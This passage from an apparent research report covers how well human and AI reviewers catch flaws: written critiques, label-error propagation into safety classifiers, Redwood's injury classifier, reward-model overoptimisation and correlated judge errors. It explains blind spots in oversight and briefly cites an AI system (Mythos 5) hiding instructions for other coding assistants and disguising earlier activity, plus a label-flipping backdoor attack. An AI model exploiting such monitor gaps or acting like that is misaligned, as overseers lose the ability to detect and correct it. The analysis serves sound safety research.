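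### Which formats these experiments tested

Most of this evidence concerns labels. Wen and colleagues reduced every answer to "correct" or "incorrect", Xu and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about deception, and the specialists in Huang and colleagues' study chose among "supported", "inconclusive" and "contradictory".

Scalar ratings have had less testing. The five-point agreement ratings that Dong and colleagues collected helped identify false scores but did not separate them cleanly from correct ones. Xu and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer. Before correction, these figures had a Brier score (the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result) of 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would get by always saying 50%. Wen and colleagues recorded confidence on five levels, but their payment scheme discouraged people from saying they were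 unsure. On the question-answering task, people accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence after the model's training, so their ratings did not help identify these errors. For programs, they mostly chose 75%, which showed some doubt.

None of these experiments asked people to choose the more correct of two outputs, before or after training. This is a large gap because developers train reward models on such comparisons. Seeing a correct output next to a wrong one might help people notice a subtle error, but they might also pick the more persuasive one. Annotators in the study by Wen and colleagues wrote down their reasons, but the researchers used these as examples and did not score them as critiques.

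Errors were also common in all of these tests. About half of the outputs shown to people in the study by Wen and colleagues were wrong, as were 84% of the known-answer claims in the study by Huang and colleagues. People would probably miss an even larger share of subtle errors if those errors were also rare, but none of these experiments tested errors that were both subtle and rare.

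## Written critiques as a form of judgment

A written critique identifies a specific flaw, so a second person can check for that flaw alone. If the first person gives only a verdict of "safe" or "correct", the second has to check the whole output.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) contains a good example of a written critique. ChatGPT was asked to write a program that opens files only if they are inside a directory called "/safedir". Its program checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticize code, wrote that an attacker could get around this check by giving another directory a similar name or by using a symbolic link, which is a shortcut to another location. A reviewer can confirm the first point in a minute, because "/safedir2/passwords" also begins with "/safedir" and the program would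 open it.

Reviewers can use the confirmed flaw to label the program unsafe or to rate the flaw's severity by what an attacker could read. They can also use it to revise the program, but someone has to check the revision too. CriticGPT's proposed fix was to compare the two paths directory by directory. This stops an attack that uses a similar name but not one that uses a symbolic link, because the comparison covers only the text of the path. The same critique also listed as a problem that the program could read files but not write to them, which nobody had asked for.

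People write critiques, and developers also use model-written critiques to help people judge outputs. A study of people who had this help doesn't show how well they would have critiqued the outputs on their own.

### How to measure the reliability of text

Kappa and the ICC need labels or numbers, so researchers compare written critiques by the flaws they list. Suppose two reviewers read the July 2026 transcript. One lists the malicious code, the fake identities and the hidden instructions for coding assistants. The other lists the malicious code and the edits that made earlier activity look harmless. The lists contain three and two flaws, with one in common, so their overlap, measured by F1, is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. The score is low even though all four flaws are real, because the reviewers noticed different things. Overlap can also be high because reviewers made the same mistakes.

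Overlap can also give a rough estimate of how much both reviewers missed. If one finds a real flaws, the other finds b, and m of these are the same, the total is about

a × b / m

The overlap between two reviewers' critiques can be used to estimate how many flaws both missed, much as ecologists estimate animal populations from repeated catches. If one reviewer finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with six in common, there are probably about 20 in total. The reviewers have found 16 between them, so about four remain. This method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some are obvious and others well hidden, the estimate will be too low.

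A second measure is the share of reported flaws that other people confirm. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) measured something similar for a language task. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 explanations without knowing who had written them. Most of the other annotators accepted the explanation in 83% of cases, and the writers rejected 11% of their own. Labeling an item and explaining the label took about three minutes, while judging an explanation took about half a minute.

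When the researchers kept only the answers that colleagues had accepted, agreement on the labels (alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.69. Part of this rise is automatic, because the filter removes answers that colleagues disagreed with.

Neither measure shows how many flaws everyone missed, so researchers also count how many planted flaws reviewers find. This count can mislead if used alone, because a reviewer who lists every conceivable problem will find all the planted flaws. The confirmation rate can mislead as well, since it will be 100% for a reviewer who reports only one flaw that is certain to be real.

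### Planted flaws in summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) measured both confirmed and planted flaws. Annotators at OpenAI read summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and listed as many flaws as they could. They had no time limit but were told to read only as much of the text as they needed. In half of the conditions, they also saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt or edit. Human writers had made some of the summaries deliberately misleading by planting a subtle flaw in each.

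| | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which annotators found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques of misleading summaries judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Unaided annotators missed nearly three-quarters of the planted flaws, and annotators with help still missed more than half. The 18-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points.

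The share of valid critiques hardly changed, but annotators wrote more critiques, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, judging by the published figures. Anyone who measured severity by the number of critiques would therefore be partly counting mistakes. The people who had planted the flaws also decided which critiques were valid, so there was no independent check.

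People rated the model's critiques helpful less often than human-written ones. The model's critiques probably helped by giving people more possible flaws to consider. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and annotators edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they adopted.

### Inserted bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues used a harder task and a stronger model. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. They asked the contractors to check that a critic model missed the bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience with Python, then reviewed the programs. They could run the code and took about 50 minutes per program.

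CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the paid reviewers did. The researchers think this was mainly because the people wrote shorter reviews. Some reviewers also didn't know particular software libraries, and some bugs were very hard to find.

Contractors who did not know who wrote each critique preferred the models' critiques to people's more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. On bugs that annotators had already noticed in ordinary work, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The second test favored people because a person had already found every bug in it.

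The models' critiques contained far more invented bugs and nitpicks than people's, although CriticGPT's had fewer than ChatGPT's. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced critiques about as complete as the originals, with fewer invented bugs and nitpicks. The edited critiques beat those written by people alone in 60% of comparisons. The reviewers mostly kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they helped more by removing false alarms than by finding missed bugs.

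CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases that person found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second person lowered the rating of "flawless" answers by a similar amount only 6% of the time. The difference may overstate how much critiques help people find errors, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and some critiques may have persuaded people of problems that weren't there.

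On very hard problems, critiques made no significant difference. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a correct and a wrong solution to a programming-competition problem, with a critique of each, and could not run the code. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find wrong ones that could fool people, and the critic model could not find the bugs in those either.

Today's models are far more capable than the ones in these two studies, so the results for model critiques are mainly of historical interest. The results for unaided people are less likely to have changed.

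### Whether giving reasons makes annotators more accurate

Writing down a reason might improve an annotator's judgment even if nobody reads it. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell et al., 2020) tested this with online workers who judged whether 700 web pages were relevant to a search. Some workers only rated the page. Others also pasted two or three sentences from the page to support their rating. In a third version, a reviewer saw a worker's rating and excerpt, then confirmed or changed the rating.

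| Task | Accuracy of one final judgment | Kappa between workers |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 65% | 0.61 |
| Rating and excerpt | 80% | 0.79 |
| Rating and excerpt, then a reviewer | 85% | 0.85 |

One worker who gave an excerpt was nearly as accurate as a majority vote of five who didn't (84%). Experienced workers took only two seconds longer when they gave an excerpt (29 seconds rather than 27). However, careless workers may have avoided or abandoned the excerpt task, which would make it look more effective than it was. The reviewers' kappa was also high partly because they all saw the same first answer.

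*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) randomly assigned university students to groups, which largely avoids self-selection. The students wrote a proposal for a data analysis, received eight AI suggestions and decided which to accept. The researchers had put flaws in half of the suggestions, such as an invented theory with invented references. Students who had to justify each decision accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for students who didn't have to. They also accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions (86% compared with 81%).

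In signal detection terms, these figures imply that students' sensitivity to flaws rose from about 0.5 to 1.3. Greater caution alone doesn't explain this, because it would also have led them to reject more of the sound suggestions. But many of the justifications were superficial, so some of the benefit may have come from slowing down.

Both experiments required people to give a reason for either answer. If a safety form asks for a reason only after "unsafe", "safe" becomes the quicker answer, and reviewers could miss more dangerous transcripts. But it is much easier to quote a line that makes a transcript dangerous than one that shows it is safe.

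Asking people for reasons doesn't always make them agree more. In *ER-Test* (2022), agreement on labels (kappa) was 0.74 when workers gave only labels and 0.70 when they also marked the words that supported them. The overlap between the words that workers marked was 0.78 when they only marked words and 0.66 when they also gave labels. The researchers had selected workers with a qualifying task and removed careless ones, so there may have been little room for improvement.

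In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates between AI models about short stories, and some explained their decisions. For one story, judges who cited physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, and the others in 4 of 16. For another story, judges who cited physical evidence were right in 12 of 19 cases, and the others in 31 of 41. No type of reason protected judges from the biases the study examined.

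Oesterling and colleagues add that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, and may invent an explanation afterwards. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to learn what rule an annotator followed. It matters less in a safety review, where a second person can check the reason against the transcript. An annotator might flag a session out of vague unease and only later find a line of malicious code to justify the flag, but the code is just as dangerous as if they had found it first.

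Annotators can also use their reasons to persuade one another. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) paired online workers who disagreed about what a sentence implied and let them argue in a live chat. Individual accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points in an earlier system that showed each worker one prewritten argument for the other side. A discussion like this could help a lone annotator who notices a hidden backdoor convince the others, but it only works if correct arguments are more persuasive than false ones.

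### Convincing critiques that are wrong

People don't always recognize the better argument. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared people's ratings of forecasters' written explanations with the accuracy of the forecasts. The raters judged many features correctly, such as tending to give lower ratings to explanations based on gut feeling, which went with less accurate forecasts. But they gave the most weight to length, even though longer explanations went with slightly less accurate forecasts. They also gave too much credit for a factual style and penalized extreme confidence too little. Among highly rated explanations, higher ratings did not go with more accurate forecasts. If people judge safety critiques in the same way, a long, confident critique that raises a false alarm may convince them more than a short one that identifies a real flaw.

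A doubtful verdict can also come with a clear explanation. In *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge chatbot replies to people in crisis by answering five yes-or-no questions about each reply and giving a reason for each answer. Human annotators preferred these reasons to those from an earlier method, but the resulting scores correlated at only about 0.45 with experts' scores. The experts agreed fairly well with one another (kappa 0.70).

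The reasons are still useful for checking individual verdicts. In one case, a user described harming herself, and GPT-4o marked the reply down for not asking her any open-ended questions about her distress. A professional can read the reply to verify this, and can also decide whether asking such questions is a good test of safety.

A correct verdict can be based on a bad critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that write a critique of two outputs before choosing the better one. In one example, a model chose the better of two answers about the French Revolution, but its critique praised that answer's structure and called both answers factually correct. A person had pointed out historical errors in the rejected answer.

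The researchers found that 20–30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, even for some of the strongest models they tested. A model that guesses between two outputs will be right half the time, and it's impossible to tell from its choices alone which ones were guesses. However, the researchers counted a critique as flawed if it differed too much from a person's, so some of these critiques may have identified real problems that the person missed.

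### Training on critiques

Wang and colleagues then tested whether people's critiques could improve a reward model. During training, the model earned credit for choosing the better output, plus extra credit if its critique matched a person's on the main points. Averaged over seven test sets, it chose the better output 64.8% of the time, compared with 61.6% for a model trained only on which output was better. The researchers also used each reward model to train a chatbot. AI judges preferred the chatbot trained with the critique-based reward model in 52% of comparisons and the other chatbot in 39%.

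GPT-5-mini judged the model's critiques much more reliably when it compared their main points with those of a person's critique than when it decided directly whether they were correct. On 49 critiques that the researchers had checked themselves, it gave the right verdict for 42 with the comparison and 24 without it.

This method could discourage a model from mentioning hidden dangers, such as sabotage, when it is trained on critiques by people who missed them. A critique earned the extra credit only if its overlap with the person's critique, measured by F1, was above 0.5. If a person notices one flaw, and the model names that flaw and two other real ones, the overlap is 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.5, so the model gets no extra credit. It would have earned the credit by naming only the flaw the person saw.

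Human critiques to train on are also scarce. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a training set of 60,000 comparisons, including some about safety, but only 12,000 have human critiques. Wang and colleagues found that giving the extra credit only where critiques were available worked worse than not using critiques at all, so they had to train another model to predict it for the rest.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studied how much more a model can learn from a written assessment than from a score. An "expert" read a small sample of a weaker model's outputs, assessed each output in writing and scored it. The researchers used this feedback to train a reward model, trained the weaker model on the reward model's scores, and then collected new feedback.

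For short stories, this method achieved about 80% of the improvement from having the expert score every output, with up to 20 times fewer expert judgments. For plans of AI safety experiments, it achieved the full improvement with ten times fewer. Reward models trained only on the expert's scores were much less robust. The weaker model soon learned to write stories that such a reward model scored highly but the expert considered worse.

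In both tasks, a stronger AI model took the place of a human expert. The experiment therefore shows that detailed text can provide more useful information than a score, but it doesn't show how well the method handles the gaps and mistakes in people's critiques.

### Cost, coverage and lost detail

Critiques take too long to be used for a first search through a large collection. At 50 minutes each, critiquing the 1,000,000 transcripts in the earlier example would take one person more than 400 years of full-time work. Critiquing only the 10,089 that annotators had flagged would take one person about four years, but a team of 50 could do it in about a month.

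Written critiques also cover problems unevenly, because reviewers write about what they happen to notice. A form with specific items, like the 30-item one that Bentley and colleagues gave clinicians, makes everyone consider the same questions. Models trained to write critiques can have similar gaps. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

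A form, however, covers only the dangers its designers thought of. A checklist about hacking might well have no box for the instructions that Mythos 5 tried to hide for other people's coding assistants, so an annotator who had to choose a category would have put them under a more general one. In a critique, the annotator could describe them.

Some dangers may be hard to put into words. Saunders and colleagues found that their models could sometimes recognize a poor summary without being able to say what was wrong. A company that ignored every warning that didn't name a specific flaw would miss correct suspicions of this kind. But looking for a specific flaw can reveal what an overall judgment misses. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critic models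 still found the bug about 54% of the time.

Written critiques lose much of their benefit if people turn them back into general scores. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but agreed much more on whether a critique mentioned a particular known bug. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, annotators agreed about 75% of the time on which critique was more helpful, no more often than they agreed on which summary was better. Asking whether a particular flaw is present keeps the judgment specific, and keeping the critique with the resulting label lets a later reviewer correct the label if the flaw turns out not to be real.

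## How label errors pass into safety classifiers and reward models

Developers train classifiers on far more labels than anyone can recheck, so some errors always get through. Scattered errors do little harm, and a classifier can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. But if annotators consistently overlook one kind of danger, the classifier will usually miss it too.

### Even and concentrated errors

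Suppose annotators label a dangerous item "safe" with probability m and a safe item "dangerous" with probability f. Among items with certain features, let q be the share that are truly dangerous. A classifier trained on enough of these labels will give such items a score of

score = (1 − m) × q + f × (1 − q) = (1 − m − f) × q + f

This is the earlier relation between a model's failure rate and the share of outputs flagged, applied to each kind of item separately.

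If the miss rate m and the false-flag rate f are the same for every item and add up to less than 1, more dangerous items still get higher scores. For example, if annotators miss 60% of dangerous items and wrongly flag 1% of safe ones, unmistakably dangerous items score 0.40 and unmistakably safe ones 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 would miss all the dangerous items, as would a majority vote of many such annotators, but a threshold of 0.2 would catch them all. The lower threshold works because the classifier combines labels from thousands of similar items, which averages out the annotators' errors.

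Averaging doesn't help if the errors are concentrated. Suppose that 90% of dangerous items are obvious and 10% are subtle. One team of annotators misses 12.5% of both kinds. Another misses 5% of the obvious items and 80% of the subtle ones, which also averages 12.5%. Ignoring false alarms, and assuming that the classifier can recognize both kinds, the results are:

| | Even misses | Concentrated misses |
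|---|---|---|
| Annotators' overall miss rate | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Classifier's score for obvious items | 0.875 | 0.95 |
| Classifier's score for subtle items | 0.875 | 0.20 |
| Dangerous items missed at a threshold of 0.5 | None | 10% (all the subtle ones) |

The second classifier catches none of the subtle items, although its annotators caught a fifth of them. It still looks like an improvement because it misses 10% of dangerous items overall, fewer than the annotators did.

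A threshold of 0.15 would solve the problem in this example, but only because nothing harmless resembles the subtle items. Suppose that only one in ten items with these features is dangerous, and annotators wrongly flag 1% of the others. The score is then (1 − 0.8 − 0.01) × 0.1 + 0.01, or about 0.03. Harmless sessions full of hacking jargon, which annotators wrongly flag 5% of the time, score 0.05. With perfect labels the scores would have been 0.10 and 0, so the errors have reversed the ranking. Any threshold low enough to catch the subtle danger also flags every session full of jargon. If annotators never recognize a kind of danger, it scores no higher than safe items.

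A classifier might still catch some dangerous items that annotators overlooked if those items resemble dangers the annotators recognized. However, the more examples of an overlooked kind are labeled "safe" in the training data, the more firmly the classifier learns to make an exception for that kind.

Real errors are probably concentrated to some degree. The students who relabeled WildGuardMix changed more of the disguised requests than of the plain ones from safe to harmful, and the blood-cell classifiers largely repeated their annotators' misses. Attackers can also concentrate errors on purpose. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) describes an attack on an image classifier that changes 3% of the training labels and nothing else. The attack works on 99.7% of images that contain the attacker's trigger and lowers accuracy on ordinary images by only about three percentage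 points.

Even random label errors can harm a classifier if it memorizes them. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which neural networks learned completely random labels perfectly, then failed on new data. Random errors therefore average out only if the classifier has enough similar examples and training stops before it fits every individual label.

Test labels can hide a classifier's advantage over its annotators. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), three annotators labeled Arabic comments for sexism, and the errors of all the models tested were concentrated on comments where the annotators disagreed. If one annotator recognizes sexism that the other two miss, a model that agrees with that annotator is marked wrong.

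### Redwood Research's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to build a classifier that would almost never miss. The project used injuries in fiction as a harmless substitute for catastrophes. A language model took three sentences from a fan-fiction story and generated a fourth. The classifier had to reject the new sentence if it introduced an injury or revealed that a known injury was worse than it seemed. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as an injury, including illness and death.

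Contractors labeled each snippet "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". For training, the researchers counted "Unsure" as injurious, accepting more false alarms to get fewer misses. Most of the training snippets (89%) had only one labeler each. When labelers' votes on a snippet were tied, the researchers used the more injurious label, unless a staff member had also labeled it.

The researchers also used adversarial training, which means finding a classifier's failures and training it on them. Contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier accepted, and GPT-3 paraphrased them. Contractors then rewrote other injurious snippets with a tool that suggested word changes to lower the classifier's score.

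For the main test, two people labeled each of 100,033 ordinary snippets, and a third settled disagreements. In the final labels, 2,447 snippets (2.4%) were marked as injurious. The first two people disagreed on only 391 snippets (0.39%), which implies a kappa of about 0.92 if both answered "Yes" about equally often. However, 391 is 16% of the number of snippets marked as injurious. If every disagreement came from one person missing a real injury, each person missed about 9% of injuries. If their misses were also independent, both would have missed about 19 of the same injuries, and the third person would never have seen those snippets.

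The classifiers' test results looked much better than this. Depending on the training data, the classifiers missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious snippets. The researchers achieved this by setting the threshold at a score of about 0.002, which also made them reject about a quarter of the safe snippets. These rejections did little harm to the stories, because the language model could write another sentence. People preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The same threshold would create a lot of unnecessary work for people reviewing transcripts, since only about 9% of the flags in this test were correct.

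Because the classifiers had so few recorded misses, errors in the test labels matter more than errors by the classifiers. The researchers reread the four snippets that at least one classifier had missed and thought only one clearly described an injury. In one of the others, someone tells a character that he hadn't looked well the last time they met, which could mean that he was injured, ill or drunk. Conversely, if both labelers had missed 19 injuries and a classifier had accepted them all too, its true miss rate would be nearly 1% instead of 0.1%.

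Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary snippets, because the classifier trained without it had also missed only two. But it made the classifier harder to fool. Contractors using the tool needed 26 minutes on average to find a failure, up from 13. People disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial snippets, however, which was 26 times the rate for ordinary ones. This may be partly because the "Unsure" option was missing from the tests after a misunderstanding with the labeling company.

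The classifier could still miss blatant injuries. After about an hour of attempts, one researcher got it to accept a sentence in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly, followed by irrelevant details about ships and pilots.

In Filan's podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for a much lower failure rate, and he thought the contractors had tried only a handful of strategies. He also regretted the broad definition of injury, which filled the adversarial tests with ambiguous cases. He recommended defining catastrophe narrowly for testing and more broadly for training, so that the classifier learns to reject borderline cases as a safety margin.

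### When overseers miss the danger

Ziegler and colleagues assumed that overseers can recognize any catastrophe they are shown during training, even if checking every output in real use would be impractical. In an interview, Ziegler distinguished two problems: an AI system's actions can be hard to judge, and a single rare failure can be dangerous. The project addressed only the second, so it used a task that people without special training could judge.

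This is a reasonable way to study one problem at a time, but behavior relevant to catastrophic risk often involves both problems. Unaided annotators missed most of the flaws planted in summaries, even with no time limit.

Adversarial training depends heavily on the assumption that people can recognize danger. Redwood's contractors could submit a snippet as a successful attack only if they believed it was injurious, so the method finds dangers that people recognize and the classifier misses. If people also miss a danger, they won't submit it as an attack, and they will label any examples of it in the ordinary training data "safe". Further rounds of training would make the classifier more reliable at catching the dangers people recognize, and a growing share of its remaining misses would be dangers that people miss too.

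### Reversed preferences

An annotator makes an error in a preference comparison by choosing the worse output. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly reversed some of the choices in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. With 30% of the choices reversed, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

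These percentages make the worst results look better than they are, because guessing is right half the time. If a reward model's accuracy had been 70%, keeping 79% of it would mean ordering only about 55% of pairs correctly. Most of the results were much better than this, however, and the noisy-label formula explains why. If a share p of choices is reversed, the probability that the data favor output A changes from P to

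p + (1 − 2p) × P

If each label has a 30% chance of being reversed, a 90% preference for A becomes 66%. A is still preferred, so a reward model that learns this probability orders the pair correctly. Similarly, as Shen and colleagues reversed more choices, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved toward 50% instead of switching to favor the other output.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found similar results for graded preferences. Replacing 25% of the labels with random ones lowered average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 80.4%. On RewardBench's safety tasks, accuracy stayed above 74% unless all the labels were random. The paper suggests that safety preferences provide a clearer signal. But these tasks mostly compare refusals with compliance, which is usually easy to judge, so the result doesn't show that random labels would do as little harm when the task is to judge hidden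 sabotage.

Randomly flipped labels also do less harm than real labeling mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, so errors depend on the prompt. It also warns that reward models memorize wrong patterns, which later training amplifies.

Accuracy on pairs may therefore be weak evidence about the final model. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), models trained to write summaries and dialogue could be highly sensitive to the share of wrong preferences. Removing unreliable comparisons was the most effective remedy. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences harmed the reward model, and that reversing labels identified as wrong improved it.

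But some cleaning methods remove or reverse labels that conflict with most labels on similar items. If only one annotator correctly flags a rare danger, these methods can undo that warning too.

### Errors that training seeks out

A reward model's errors matter more once developers use its scores to train another model, because that training favors whatever scores highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

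| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the model writes it | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| True acceptability | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Reward score | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

If testers drew random pairs of different outputs, the reward model would order about 92% of them correctly, because few pairs would include output 3. But a model trained only to maximize the score would always write output 3, and average acceptability would fall from 0.74 to 0.4.

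An error in the scores does harm if it raises the scores of bad outputs that the model being trained can learn to produce. Even a large error can be harmless if it is the same in every score, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes.

Developers usually try to limit this harm by penalizing the model for moving away from its original behavior. They measure the change with the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of

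ln(new probability of the output / original probability of the output)

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

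Their proof works by making extremely high-scoring outputs slightly more common. Suppose the new model produces outputs with scores above t in 10/t of cases, which adds at least about 10 points to its average score. The cost depends on how rare those outputs were originally. In the heavy-tailed column below, their original probability was 1/t³, and in the light-tailed column it was e^(−t):

| Score threshold t | Share of outputs above it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
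|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the rating errors have a heavy tail, the model can gain 10 points with almost no penalty by producing one extremely overrated output in 100,000. Its other outputs hardly change, so it becomes no more useful. If the errors have a light tail, the same gain always carries a penalty of about 10.

Kwa and colleagues proved that, with heavy tails, some models can reach any average score with almost no divergence from the original. Training won't necessarily find those models, and the researchers think other outcomes are more likely under the standard penalty. They also proved that if true quality has no upper limit, and errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, then weakening the penalty lets true quality grow without limit.

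Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails if annotators share a blind spot. The researchers give an example in which the reward model scores very good and very bad outputs exactly but makes large random errors on middling ones. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, the highest scores nearly all go to middling outputs with lucky errors. Choosing outputs with ever higher scores then brings average quality to one standard deviation above the mean and no further. (The paper gives this limit as zero, but the highest-scoring outputs come from the top of the middling range.)

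Kwa and colleagues also examined two openly available reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. An automated search for text with extreme scores found nothing more than about two points above average. The highest-scoring text was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02 points. Earlier experiments had nevertheless found that training too hard on a reward model lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on true quality, which means that light tails are not enough to make a reward model safe to optimize.

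In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested how heavy-tailed rewards affect training. They raised a reward model's scores to powers as high as 10, keeping each score's sign, and trained a small language model on the results. With the KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. A penalty based on the Rényi divergence prevented most of the collapse because it more severely penalizes large increases in the probability of any output.

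The researchers created these heavy tails artificially and used another reward model in place of human judgments, but the experiment still shows a weakness of accuracy tests. Raising scores to a power in this way keeps their order, so both versions of the reward model would be right on the same pairs, yet one was far more dangerous to train on. The size of the gaps between scores, which comparisons estimate poorly, can determine what the trained model does.

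Best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n outputs and the reward model picks one, is less exposed to this problem because it can make any output at most n times as likely. If one output in a million is extremely overrated, choosing the best of 100 will select it at most once in 10,000 attempts. To check for less extreme errors, developers can label the outputs that a reward model ranks highest instead of a random sample. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes an audit of this kind, which compares the reward model's ranking of outputs with their true quality.

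### Labels written by other models

Many developers now use language models to write or correct the labels for safety classifiers. *DT-Guard* (2026) collected about 1.9 million samples from datasets with conflicting definitions, had one model, GLM-5.1, relabel them, and compared the new labels with the originals. Relabeling with one model makes the labels more uniform, but it can also replace many people's scattered errors with one model's consistent ones. According to the noisy-label formula, this could make the classifier worse even if the total number of errors falls.

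In *Protect* (2025), a model changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly from "violation" to "no violation". The developers regard these changes as corrections of false alarms, and many probably were. But a model that misses a subtle danger would also change the label to "no violation", so the number of changes doesn't show how many were corrections and how many were new errors.

Filtering a dataset can remove the examples that would reveal a blind spot. The pipeline in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) discards any item labeled unsafe that a panel of AI judges does not also identify as unsafe. Suppose a dataset has 900 obvious dangers and 100 subtle ones, and the judges recognize 95% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. After filtering, 855 obvious dangers and 20 subtle ones remain. A classifier that catches every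 obvious danger and no subtle one would catch 90% of the original dangers, but it would appear to catch 98% if the test set went through the same filter.

Requiring unanimity has a similar effect. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models marked the words that made a prompt unsafe, and a word counted only if all three marked it. A classifier trained on these labels matched people's markings less well than one trained with the researchers' own labeling method. For example, if each model independently marked 95% of obvious unsafe words and 60% of subtle ones, all three would mark 86% of the obvious words but only 22% of the subtle ones.

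Developers sometimes have people check a sample of the labels. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two people reviewed 128 items; one agreed with all the labels and the other with 127. By the rule of three, even a perfect result on 128 items is compatible with an error rate of about 2.3%. If subtle dangers made up 1% of the dataset, the sample would include only one or two, too few to show whether the labels were usually wrong about them.

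AI judges tend to make the same errors, so adding more of them helps less than adding independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one group of benchmarks, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With a binary label, two judges that are both wrong always give the same answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two kinds of automated judge.

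Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the effect. If two models miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors they are checking for, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two models each miss 20% of dangerous items. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same 4% of items. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average the researchers measured for models' written answers, both would miss the same 8%. Comparing the two models' answers would then expose 60% of the first model's misses instead of 80%.

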